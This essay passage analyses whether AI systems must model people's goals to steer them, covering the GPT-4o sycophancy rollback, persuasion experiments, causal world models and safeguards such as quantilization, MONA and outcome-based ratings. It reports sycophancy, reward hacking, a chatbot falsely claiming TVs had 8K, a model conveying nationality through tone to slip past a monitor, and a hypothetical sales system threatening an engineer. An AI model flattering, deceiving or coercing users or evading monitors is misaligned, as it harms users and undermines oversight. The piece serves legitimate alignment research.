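On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The update flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. The next day it began restoring the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours.

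In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published the same week, OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. In a fuller account on 2 May, it explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Such a signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

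The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment, so we can't tell from its account how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up data. *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, a collection of reactions to the episode, reports that former OpenAI employee Ryan Lowe considers it risky to include thumbs-up data at all because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

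Before release, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their feedback and behavior with those of other users. The users who tried it seemed to like it. The company's standard evaluations also looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive results from users.

The trial with users also measured approval, so it was poorly suited to catching a model that had become too good at winning approval. Kumar and Garrabrant feared the same problem with audits. OpenAI chose between versions partly by how much users liked them, and a version that flattered users did well, so the company could end up with a flattering model without anyone there wanting one.

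### Does training on approval create the flattery?

The GPT-4o episode fits a common explanation, in which people prefer to hear that they are right and models learn from their feedback to tell them so. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) summarises evidence of the behaviour itself. In one comparison, 11 models protected users' self-image more often than human advisers did, by an average of 45 percentage points. The models endorsed whichever side the user took in 48 per cent of moral conflicts.

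But models may acquire most of this tendency before they are trained on people's preferences. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three families of models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. It measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when a user objected, how often it shared the opinions a user had expressed, and how often it protected a user's self-image. Training on people's preferences raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and lowered it or left it unchanged in the other five.

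By the time the models had learned from examples of good answers, they were on average about as sycophantic as the finished versions. Even models that had only learned to continue text took the user's side on questions of opinion about 72 per cent of the time, when they had two options to choose from. (Evidence on such models is mixed. *Locating Sycophancy* mentions one study that found sycophancy in them and a later check that did not find it in OpenAI's.)

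Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choices of training data may be more to blame than users' preferences. Their results don't rule out OpenAI's explanation, because they studied models trained on fixed collections of comparisons, whereas OpenAI had added feedback from people using its product. Approval may also enter training indirectly. OpenAI says that some of its example answers come from existing models, which may already flatter users.

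Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied people's choices directly. They used a language model to grade how much each answer in three large collections of human judgements agreed with the user.

| Collection | Preferred answer agrees more | Both agree equally | Preferred answer agrees less |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: paid workers judging helpfulness | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena: visitors comparing chatbots | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
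| Community Alignment: people in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

People leaned towards agreement in all three collections, but only slightly in the last. Much of this preference was reasonable because the user was right. The collections differed more when the user was wrong. For mistaken claims about morals or relationships, visitors to Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 percentage points, while the people in Community Alignment slightly favoured the less agreeable one. What a model learns from approval therefore depends on who gives the approval and what they think their task is.

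Developers often use a language model instead of a person to grade answers during training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested what happens when the grader's instructions emphasise a value such as empathy or social harmony. They chose 20 values because they seemed likely to favour agreement. A small model trained on the resulting grades agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than one trained on grades from instructions that played down the same values. When the values were picked at random, emphasising them sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

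Even a modest increase can matter to a user, but these results suggest that approval training often strengthens a habit the model already has. This matches the math of RLHF, which multiplies the probabilities of answers the model might have given anyway.

### What people engage with and what they say they want

Flattery is easiest to identify when the user has said something false. In many other cases, the only way to learn whether what people approve of differs from what they want is to ask them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) asked Twitter users in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025. Twitter ranked posts with a behaviour model that predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as sharing a post or lingering on it for two minutes.

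In February 2023, researchers collected the first ten posts that Twitter's algorithm would have shown to each of 806 users, along with the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. They mixed the posts together and asked users whether they wanted to see more like each one. Overall, users rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated its political posts lower than the recent ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. The algorithm also selected posts that were angrier and showed more hostility between political camps, and its political posts left readers feeling angrier.

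Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spent more time on the platform when the algorithm ranked the posts they saw, so it was succeeding by the company's measure. It was also a little better than date order at showing people what they said they wanted, except in politics, where anger can hold people's attention even when they would rather not see a post.

A newer study compares posts with people's values instead of their opinions of each post. According to Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026), Ziv Epstein and colleagues asked 715 users of X (formerly Twitter) about 19 basic values. The algorithm was more likely to boost posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that matched them. The researchers attribute this to people being more likely to engage with posts they disagree with.

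A platform may not have to accept this trade-off. Northwestern University (2026) describes an experiment in which a feed gave less space to the most prolific posters and to posts likely to be toxic. This feed reduced exposure to toxic posts compared with other ways of ranking, without making the platform less enjoyable.

Asking people what they want also has problems. When Milli and colleagues rearranged each user's posts by the user's answers, the feed contained less anger and hostility. But most of the improvement came from removing posts by the user's political opponents, while attacks on those opponents remained about as common. In the Facebook audit described earlier, by contrast, the engagement ranking pushed other groups' posts down. People may prefer their own political side more deliberately than they prefer their own race or religion. The researchers also had only about 20 posts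 per user to rearrange, half of them chosen by the engagement algorithm, so users may have had few civil posts from opponents to prefer.

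## What does a system lose by not modelling a person's goals?

Flattery, confident wording and patterns of rewards all work in familiar settings, where a system can collect many answers to similar offers. A defender of premise 2 can still argue that not knowing a person's goals is a handicap elsewhere, and this is partly right. A system that doesn't model goals loses little when it tries to change a stranger's opinion. It loses more when circumstances change before it can collect new answers, and it is poorly suited to finding what is good for someone.

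### Does it help to know about the person?

If steering depends on knowing what people want, a language model should persuade them much better when it has information about them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to a language model that argued for a set position, and rated the statement again. The researchers compared these final ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

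In the simplest version, a model received the participant's first rating and a written explanation of it. In others, the training data also included nine personal facts, such as age, gender and party.

The researchers also tried two methods that did not need this information. In the first, another model learned from 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the listener's opinion. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the largest predicted shift, much as the pump tool chose between drafts. In the second, the researchers told the chatbot to focus on facts and evidence. The table shows the average gains in percentage points. Most of the baselines come from a later manuscript of the study by Hackenburg and colleagues.

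| What the researchers added | Shift in opinion without it | Gain | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 8.5 | 0.43 | 5% |
| Replies chosen by the predictor, open models | 7.3 | 2.32 | 32% |
| Replies chosen by the predictor, developers' own chatbots | 9.8 | 0.63 | 6% |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.29 | 27% |

With the predictor, a small open model that anyone can download became at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. The predictor helped the developers' own chatbots much less, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the choice between them to matter much. It made those chatbots hardly more persuasive than personal information did. The study therefore shows that a model can shift opinions by 8 or 9 points without personal information, but not that predicting responses always works better than knowing about people.

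Two of the other instructions required more attention to the listener. Moral reframing presents a policy in terms of the listener's own moral values, and deep canvassing draws out the listener's experiences. Both persuaded people less than the plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible.

A defender of premise 2 can reply that the personal information was thin. Demographic facts don't settle what a person's goals are, since two 45-year-old women who vote for the same party may want opposite things from a new airport. The written explanations come closer, since someone might write that she opposes a runway because she wants to sleep at night, but they cover only one opinion. All the chatbots could also learn from what participants wrote during the conversation, which lasted seven turns on average. The experiment therefore measured how much extra information adds to a conversation, not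 what a persuader could achieve with a full account of someone's goals.

Another trial seemed to find a much larger benefit. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people take part in short online debates against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that participants would agree more with its side were 81.2 per cent higher than when they debated a person who didn't have them. Without the facts, GPT-4's estimated advantage over the same human opponents was 21.9 per cent and not statistically significant.

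The original article also said that GPT-4 did significantly better with the facts than without them, but in September 2026 Salvi and colleagues published a correction of an error in that calculation. The facts raised the odds by an estimated 48.7 per cent, with a margin of error from a 2.9 per cent decrease to a 127.6 per cent increase (p = 0.07). The trial is therefore compatible with a large benefit from personal information or with none.

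Other results are also mixed. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports two studies of charity appeals. Personalised messages raised more money than generic ones in only one study, but messages personalised for the wrong kind of recipient did worse than generic ones in both, which suggests that a mistaken model of a person can be worse than none. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) stress that their failure to find a benefit from demographic tailoring may be a lower limit on its effect, because they tested only one model and one way of prompting it.

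### Persuading with more arguments

The most persuasive systems so far seem to rely on making many claims. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with several groups of people, including 56 elite debaters who had helped choose the topics and spent about eight hours preparing. The models shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited a model to messages of human length, written at human speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had extra coaching.

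The human persuaders reported relying more on stories, their partner's values, or questions and careful listening than on facts in 71 per cent of their conversations. These conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied on facts.

Hackenburg and colleagues can't tell why more claims persuade more people. They mention that a longer list may be more likely to include an argument that appeals to the listener. Suppose each claim has an independent 5 per cent chance of doing so. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹² = 46 per cent with 12 claims, and 1 − 0.95³⁷ = 85 per cent with 37. A persuader who knew what the listener cared about might need only one claim, but a language model that doesn't know this can produce 37 almost instantly.

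The same study also measured behaviour by having either a model or a professional canvasser ask people to give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The canvassers had typically had about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. Compared with a neutral chat, the model raised donations by an average of 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence.

Most of these effects did not last. When the researchers asked participants for their opinions again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who replied. About four and a half months after the charity appeals, the researchers detected no effect on a new donation decision. Arguments better matched to people's goals might have longer-lasting effects, but these experiments did not test this.

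### A listener who responds only to relevant facts

Better evidence for premise 2 comes from a game in which rhetoric is useless. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a persuader tried to get a listener to choose one of three proposals. Each proposal affected three things that the listener might like, dislike or not care about. The persuader knew all nine effects, but the listener did not know four of them at the start.

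We can adapt the game to the pump engineer. Suppose she wants an efficient, long-lasting pump and doesn't care about noise. Each advantage adds 1 to her score for a pump, and each drawback subtracts 1. The tool is meant to steer her to pump A. She doesn't yet know that A is efficient, that C is inefficient, or that B is both efficient and long-lasting.

| Pump | Her score at first | After learning about A and C | After learning everything |
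|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the tool shows her nothing, she chooses C, and if it shows her everything, she chooses B. To get her to choose A, it has to show her the efficiency of A and C and nothing about B. Those same two facts would not change the choice of an engineer who cared only about noise.

In the first experiment, the listener was a program that changed its choice only when new facts were relevant to its values. It answered questions truthfully but offered no other information. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did very well when it could see the program's values and what the program already knew. When o3 had to find these out by asking, it did no better than chance. Human persuaders did moderately well in both conditions.

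A persuader who fails to discover such a listener's values will therefore fail to persuade it, as premise 2 implies. But its designers made it pursue those values without error, more consistently than people pursue theirs, so predicting its responses is nearly the same as knowing its values.

In the second experiment, people played the listener with assigned values, and in the third they responded as themselves. In these experiments, o3 outperformed the human persuaders. Moore and colleagues conclude that a system can be very persuasive without planning around people's mental states, partly because people respond to rhetoric. But o3's lead was statistically significant only when o3 received information about the listener, so this information may have helped.

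### When the rules change

In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas explained why statistical models could mislead governments about the effects of new policies. The models described how people had behaved under past policies. But people's behaviour depends partly on what they expect a government to do, so a new policy can change the patterns the models rely on. Economists call this the *Lucas critique*.

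A shop can make the same mistake. Suppose it sells 100 boxes of washing powder in a normal week and 180 in a week with a surprise discount, and concludes that a permanent discount would sell 180 every week. Customers bought more that week because they expected the price to rise again, not because they were washing more clothes. Under a permanent discount, they would have no reason to stock up. A forecaster who knew what they wanted the powder for, and how they expected the price to change, could have predicted this without any experience of permanent discounts.

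A system that steers people is especially exposed to this problem, because its own success changes the circumstances it learned from. Suppose the pump engineer's colleagues used to write the summaries, and half of all pumps were reliable. They described 80 per cent of the reliable pumps confidently, but only 20 per cent of the unreliable ones. A confidently described pump was therefore reliable with probability

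0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

It was sensible for her to trust confident wording. The tool then learns that this wording wins approval and uses it for every pump, so a confidently described pump now has a 0.5 probability of being reliable. Once she realises this, confident wording will lose its effect and the tool's forecasts of her approval will be too high. The tool could have predicted this change if it had represented her as someone who wants reliable pumps and treats wording as evidence of reliability.

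The effect of this mistake depends on how quickly the tool can learn. If its acceptance rate falls by 20 percentage points and it needs 50 proposals to adjust, it loses about ten approvals. A service with millions of users might gather 50 answers in a second. But a system with only one chance to win someone's agreement can't adjust after a failure.

Modelling goals doesn't remove the risk either. The tool would also need to know what the engineer believes and how soon she will notice the wording has changed. Economists have often responded to Lucas by estimating preferences and constraints they expect to stay the same under a new policy. This requires a theory of how people form expectations and make choices, and if the theory is wrong, its forecasts can be worse than a simple projection from past behaviour.

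### What a robust forecaster must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove a result about how much information a system needs to handle changes it has never experienced. They study an agent, a system that chooses actions to achieve an objective, in an environment of variables that affect one another. A *local intervention* changes one of these variables without regard to the others, for example by fixing its value. The agent is told which intervention has taken place but cannot practise under the new conditions.

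Suppose the agent still chooses the best action after every such intervention and every random mixture of them. Richens and Everitt prove that an observer who knows its objective can then work out, from its choices alone, which variables cause which and with what probabilities. This covers every variable that influences how well the agent does, including ones it can't observe. (The theorem has exceptions, but only for environments with very finely balanced probabilities.)

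The proof works by finding the mixture of interventions at which the agent switches its decision. Imagine a forecaster that bets on whether the engineer will accept a pump, and scores a point when it is right. We tell it that someone has kept her awake all night, and that she will decide freely with probability q; otherwise a manager will reject the pump for her. If p is the probability that she accepts a pump when tired, the chance of acceptance is q × p. A perfect forecaster bets on acceptance when this is above one half and on rejection when it is below.

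Say we lower q gradually and the forecaster switches its bet at q = 0.625. Then p must be 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8. We repeat the test for a night of good sleep, and it switches at about q = 0.833, so p is 0.6. Its bets show that tiredness raises her acceptance rate by 20 percentage points. The forecaster must contain this information in some form, even if its designers never mentioned tiredness.

The result allows for the mistakes real agents make. If an agent performs slightly below the optimum, the observer can still recover an approximate causal model. The model's errors grow in proportion to the shortfall, and it may omit weak causal links.

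The theorem applies only to agents that can handle a very large set of changes, so it doesn't imply that a tool needs a causal model to win approval for ordinary pumps in an ordinary week. The proof also covers only decisions that don't affect the environment on the way to the result. This includes forecasting but not steering, because a summary wins approval by changing what the engineer believes. Richens and Everitt expect the theorem to extend to decisions that do affect the environment, since they made the assumption mainly to simplify the proofs. *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*, a later paper cited in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026), claims this extension in its title.

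### Does a causal model of a person contain her goals?

To predict how the engineer would respond to every possible change, a system would have to account for everything that influences her decisions. It would need to work out whether she would still choose efficient pumps if electricity became free, and whether a complaint from the neighbours would make her care about noise. Most people would say that anyone who could answer such questions knew a good deal about what she wants. A weaker version of premise 2 therefore seems right: steering a person reliably through any new situation requires a detailed model of what drives her decisions.

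Even a causal model of how a person responds to changes in her environment may not separate her goals from her mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann's rational, anti-rational and indifferent engineers respond the same way to every such change, so one causal model fits all three.

A causal model could still narrow the possibilities. It might show that confident wording works by raising her estimate of a pump's reliability, and that the estimate is too high. Concluding that the wording misleads her into a bad decision also requires assuming that she values reliability itself, and not the comfortable feeling of having chosen a reliable pump. Nearly everyone would accept this assumption about an engineer, but it is normative, and the system can predict and exploit her response without making it.

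Richens and Everitt also prove a converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find the best action for any objective that depends on the variables in the model. So a system that learned what influences the engineer in order to win her approval could use the same knowledge to sell her a service contract or make her doubt her colleagues. It could also use it to help her, if someone gave it an account of what would be good for her.

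### What language models encode about their users

A model that learns to predict people may also learn to represent their goals without being told to, if that is an efficient way to predict them. In that case, premise 2 might be true after all, and the systems that steered people might have succeeded because they had inferred those people's goals.

Researchers look for such information with *probes*, simple statistical models that try to predict an attribute of the user from the numbers inside a language model. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) reports that probes identified users' demographic groups with 100 per cent accuracy after users introduced themselves, directly or through hints.

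*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examines a study in which probes identified users' age, gender, education and social status with accuracies between 0.94 and 0.98. A program that only counted words and short strings of letters in the users' messages reached 0.91 to 0.98, so the probes may have detected little more than how those users wrote. The probes' accuracy is therefore not evidence that the model represented its users, though the model may still have done so.

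*Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) reported a test closer to people's wants, with a negative result. It examined how a language model represented written profiles of 1,500 users whose reviews showed whether they mostly chose romance, crime or action. Inside the model, the profiles clearly grouped by wording rather than by the users' tastes. A probe for favourite genre was right 45 per cent of the time, while guessing "romance" for everyone would have been right 53 per cent.

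Changing a representation and observing the effect gives stronger evidence. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) first asked three language models multiple-choice questions about the users in real conversations. They then compressed each model's internal state into 128 numbers, which were enough for a second copy of the model that had never seen the conversation to reproduce the answers. Altering those numbers changed what the model inferred about its user. In Llama, this changed the targeted answer 78 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for a more direct method and 13 per cent for random changes. It also changed answers about other attributes 37 per cent of the time, so the method was far from precise.

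The 13 attributes included the user's intent, which is much closer to a goal than age or gender are. When the researchers changed the intent that a model inferred, they changed whether it refused the same harmful request, so at least some inferences about users affect what language models do.

Holmov and colleagues emphasise that these are the model's beliefs about a user, which may be wrong. They found that probes trained on explicit introductions, in the style of *Reading Between the Prompts*, scored about 0.98 on similar introductions but only about 0.4 on natural conversations, where 1 is a perfect score. Language models apparently represent a user's age differently when she states it than when she reveals it indirectly over a long conversation.

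None of this research shows that language models must work out people's goals to influence them. Some of the behaviour models that steered people in the laboratory had an internal state of only three numbers, which leaves little room to represent what someone wants. Whether large language models infer goals without being asked to is still open. If they do, a developer can't rely on a system lacking this information, because it may have learned it without anyone noticing.

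### The dispute over Centaur

A similar disagreement surrounds Centaur, a model that Marcel Binz and colleagues presented in 2025. They made it by further training an existing language model on Psych-101, a collection of more than ten million choices that over 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than existing psychological models did in almost every experiment, and it coped with some changes to the tasks. Binz and colleagues described it as a model of human cognition.

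Critics accept that Centaur predicts well but deny that it explains anything. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that it proposes no mechanisms of thought, and that a similar model could fit data on any kind of behaviour, including non-human behaviour. It concludes that Centaur leads towards "a unified model of behavior *sans* cognition". *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that a system that thinks and one that doesn't can get the same score if we compare only their outputs. To claim more than a match in outputs, Centaur's supporters would have to defend the view that what matters about a mind is what it does, not how it does it.

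The dispute over Centaur matters a great deal to psychologists who want to know how people think. If the critics are right, Centaur is the most general example so far of a system that predicts choices without representing the reasons for them, but if its supporters are right, it may have recovered something like those reasons from a record of choices. A company that wanted to steer people with Centaur could ignore the dispute, because it would have the same forecasts either way.

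### Threats

Some kinds of influence seem to require knowledge of goals by their nature. A threat works only if the victim cares about what the threatener says will happen. Suppose a supplier's sales system threatens to report an old mistake of the engineer's unless she approves a bad pump. Let c be the cost to her of approving it, L the loss she would suffer if the system reported her, and q the probability she gives to its carrying out the threat. If she simply weighs these costs, she gives in when

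q × L > c

With c = 3 and L = 10, she gives in if she thinks the chance is above 30 per cent. So does an engineer with c = 6 and L = 20, and so does one who wrongly believes she would lose 10 when she would lose nothing. The system only needs to have learned that engineers like these tend to give in when the threat seems credible enough.

Knowing someone's goals isn't even enough to predict how they will respond to a threat. Another engineer might dread exposure just as much but refuse on principle to give in to threats. A system that modelled her fears but not her principle would predict that the threat would work, while one that could predict her responses would not threaten her.

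Knowing a person's goals helps a system more with its first threat than with its hundredth, when it has past results to learn from. Few systems could try out threats on thousands of people, since a failed threat may end the relationship or lead to a police investigation. For common threats, a system can rely on general knowledge instead, such as the fact that almost everyone minds losing a job. For an unusual threat, a system without a record of similar cases would need to know something about the particular person. For example, threatening to expose an engineer's secret has no force if she has already told her manager.

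### Bargaining

In a negotiation, a seller who wants the highest price the buyer will accept only needs to predict the buyer's responses. Suppose a pump costs the supplier £60,000 to make and is worth £100,000 to the plant. The plant's engineer refuses to pay more than £90,000 because she overestimates the pump's running costs. A supplier that can predict her responses charges £90,000.

A mediator who wants a fair price has a harder task. A well-known solution that John Nash proposed in 1950 chooses the price P that maximises the product of the two sides' gains:

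(P − 60) × (V − P)

Here V is what the pump is worth to the plant. The fair price is halfway between 60 and V, so it is 80 if the pump is worth 100 and 75 if it is worth 90. The engineer's refusals look the same in both cases, so the mediator can't find the fair price from them alone.

Knowing a person's goals can also help the system find deals that benefit both sides and that nobody has considered. Say the engineer insists on delivery within four weeks, but the supplier can't deliver in less than ten. Learning exactly which delivery dates she accepts won't help the supplier find a solution. If it discovers that her old pump is about to fail, it can lend her another for six weeks. A language model might suggest a loan without knowing this, because its training data includes many such deals. But it would be guessing, and its guesses would often be wrong for unusual problems.

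The Lucas critique also applies to repeated bargaining. The engineer may refuse 85 today because the supplier has always lowered its price after a refusal. If the supplier announces that it will never lower its price after a refusal again, and she believes the announcement, her past refusals no longer show what she will accept. The supplier could predict her new answers if it knew what the pump was worth to her and what she expected. Otherwise it has to make offers under the new policy and learn from her answers.

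### Serving someone over time

A company that wants to keep its customers for years has a reason to care about more than their next decision. People who get bad pumps eventually go elsewhere, as do the users in Kleinberg and colleagues' model when a platform wastes too much of their time. But leaving is also a behaviour that a company can predict. If customers stay with a harmful product because they don't notice the harm or because leaving is too much trouble, a company that measures only how long they stay will count this as a success.

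A system can serve the engineer well only if it knows which outcomes are good for her. The earlier choice between polishing a summary and running a simulation shows how much this knowledge is worth. She accepted a polished summary with probability 0.73, and it left her 1 unit better off if she enjoyed confident prose and 1 unit worse off if it misled her. The simulation left her no better or worse off.

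Suppose a helper thinks that the two explanations of her behaviour are equally likely. Polishing then gives her an average gain of

0.73 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1)) = 0

This is no better than running the simulation. If the helper could find out which explanation was true, it would polish when she enjoyed the prose and run the simulation when the prose misled her. Her average gain would be 0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.365 units. Information about her goals is therefore worth 0.365 units to a helper but nothing to a tool that counts approvals, because the tool polishes the summary whichever explanation is true.

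A helper can sometimes do without knowing all of someone's goals by measuring results that nearly everyone agrees are good or bad. The plant could record how many pumps fail in their first five years and reward the tool for proposing pumps that last. This only assumes that the engineer wants durable pumps, so nobody has to guess the rest of her goals. But the plant would have to wait five years for the failure data, while it can get her approval the same afternoon.

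## What limits steering if ignorance of goals does not?

A plant that rewarded the pump tool for pumps that last would remove the tool's incentive to polish summaries. A company can also withhold the answers the tool learns from, narrow its choice of outputs, or limit the damage a bad approval can do. None of these safeguards depends on the tool lacking information about what the engineer wants. But each has drawbacks, and with most of them her approval can still influence what the tool shows her.

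### How much a yes or no reveals

A yes-or-no answer carries at most 1 bit of information, as much as the toss of a fair coin, so a record of 400 answers holds at most 400 bits about how an engineer responds. Answers carry less on average when yes and no are not equally likely. An engineer who approves 80 per cent of proposals reveals about 0.72 bits per answer on average.

A solver's influence has a similar limit. If an independent check leaves n valid outputs, what the solver has learned can affect the engineer only through its choice among them, which conveys at most log₂ n bits. That is 3.3 bits for 10 candidates and about 10 bits for 1,000. The count must include everything the solver controls, including timing, because it may submit its output when she is tired. If it can submit any of 10 summaries at any of 8 hours, it has 80 options, or 6.3 bits.

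A few bits can be enough to steer what someone accepts. Choosing between two opening lines takes at most 1 bit, yet it raised the engineer's acceptance rate to 80 per cent, from 65 per cent when the tool picked at random. The tool can also learn which opening to use from a small part of the record. After 20 proposals with each, the efficiency opening would be ahead about 97 times in 100.

This is easy because one habit has such a large effect on her decisions. If 15 separate wording choices each added one percentage point over a random pick instead, the same 15-point gain would take 15 bits per summary. The tool would also need more than 9,000 proposals for the expected gap between the better and worse version of each choice to reach twice its standard error.

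So the number of bits limits how finely a solver can tailor its outputs to a person, but not how strongly she responds to them. A company also needs to know how much more often she accepts the most persuasive valid output than an average one. In the example with many drafts, picking the best of ten took at most 3.3 bits and raised acceptance from 50 to 82 per cent. Picking from 1,000 drafts instead of ten took up to 6.6 more bits but raised acceptance by only another 14 percentage points.

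### Withholding the record

The most direct safeguard is to keep acceptance records out of training. The pump tool would learn from simulations and test rigs, so it would never learn that openings about efficiency lead to acceptance more often.

Withholding the record would also lose useful information. If the engineer rejects a pump because it won't fit through the door of the plant room, the tool will keep proposing pumps that size. Someone could read her rejections and turn the sound ones into technical requirements, such as a maximum width, but this takes time and judgement. Withholding the record also doesn't remove habits the tool already has, such as writing confidently, which a language model may do because people do.

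Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters also cost the company money, whereas users' ratings are free. But they think paid raters are harder to exploit, because a model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer. It can learn tricks that work on raters in general, but it can't single out the gullible ones. This protection is weaker if the raters hold the conversations themselves, because the model can learn something about them from what they write.

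### Selection by developers

Even a tool that never receives a verdict can come to suit the people who judge it, because someone decides which version to keep. Suppose a supplier builds 100 versions of the pump tool. By chance, half polish their summaries and win approval 73 per cent of the time, while the other half run simulations and win approval 50 per cent of the time. Each year the supplier replaces all the versions with copies, made in proportion to the approvals each version won. The odds that a version polishes its summaries grow by a factor of 1.46 (0.73/0.50) each year. After five years, 87 per cent of the versions polish their summaries, although none has learned anything about engineers.

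Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* how selection of this kind can undo a safeguard. They built a simple game in which an agent's reward depends on its current and previous moves.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

An agent that learns only from its immediate reward should defect, because defecting always gives 1/2 more reward in the current round. But an agent that always cooperates gets 0 per round, while one that always defects gets −1/2. Cooperating means giving up immediate reward to improve later conditions. The designers did not want agents to learn this, and agents trained in the ordinary way almost never did. The researchers then added an outer loop that regularly replaced the worst fifth of the agents with copies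 of the best fifth. In large populations, the agents often came to cooperate, although the reward had not changed.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose users grow more interested in whatever topics they see. With the outer loop, its predictions became accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further. As a remedy, they tried moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that if one learner changed a copy, another would get the benefit. This worked in the simple tests but not in the recommender.

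The study used artificial environments and doesn't show how often selection has this effect in real products. But developers do select by approval. Williams and colleagues evaluated the version of each model with the highest user ratings because, they reasoned, a developer would choose that one. OpenAI released its flattering update partly because users in a trial liked it.

A supplier can choose between versions on technical tests alone, but it still has to sell the one it chooses. If plants buy the tools their engineers enjoy using, the market will select for tools that win approval. Market selection is usually much slower than training, but no single company can stop it.

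### Fewer outputs to choose from

Another safeguard is to have separate software pick at random from the outputs that pass a technical check. With the two opening lines, this would return the acceptance rate to 65 per cent. It works only if the solver doesn't control the set of candidates, because a solver that writes all ten can word all ten confidently.

Random choice also ignores real differences in quality. If ten valid pumps have lifetimes spread evenly between 15 and 25 years, a random pick lasts 20 years on average, while the best lasts 25. The company can avoid this loss by choosing the pump on its test results and randomizing only the wording.

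Quantilization, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015, is a compromise between choosing the best option and choosing at random. The system ranks the options by score and picks randomly from, say, the top tenth. No option is then more than ten times as likely to be picked as in a random draw from all of them, which limits the system's influence to 3.3 bits however many options there are.

The company could also require every summary to give the same figures under the same headings in the same order. The tool could then no longer choose its wording, though it may still choose which pump to propose. But a rigid form has no place for an unexpected warning, such as that a seal reacts badly with the plant's cleaning fluid. Adding a box for remarks would let the tool choose its wording again.

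Rules about content don't achieve the same thing if the writer can still choose the wording. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) had a language model process invented loan applications in two steps. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. But the researchers had arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow did so only 70 per cent of the time.

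After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model's decisions still depended on nationality. In one example, it described the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one, so the tone conveyed nationality to the second step. A pump tool could also sway an engineer through tone while obeying every rule about which facts to include.

### Rewarding results

Judging a solver by what happens after acceptance changes what it is trained to achieve. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with chatbots that advised customers who needed a product with a particular feature. A customer scored 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the feature. A customer who bought a suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so someone who paid $500 when the cheapest suitable television cost $400 scored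 0.8.

When simulated customers rated the advice immediately, training raised their satisfaction but pushed their average score below zero. One trained chatbot told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. In the alternative method, a language model simulated what happened after the purchase, and the evaluator saw the outcome before rating the advice. Satisfaction and scores then both rose, and the average score ended above zero. An online study with real people also found improvements in both.

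The method works because the simulated outcome depends on the product, not on what the chatbot said about it, so raising false hopes doesn't improve the chatbot's ratings. A plant could similarly simulate five years of wear instead of waiting for it. The ratings would be only as good as the simulation, and the plant would still have to specify some of its goals, as the researchers did when they gave each customer a required feature.

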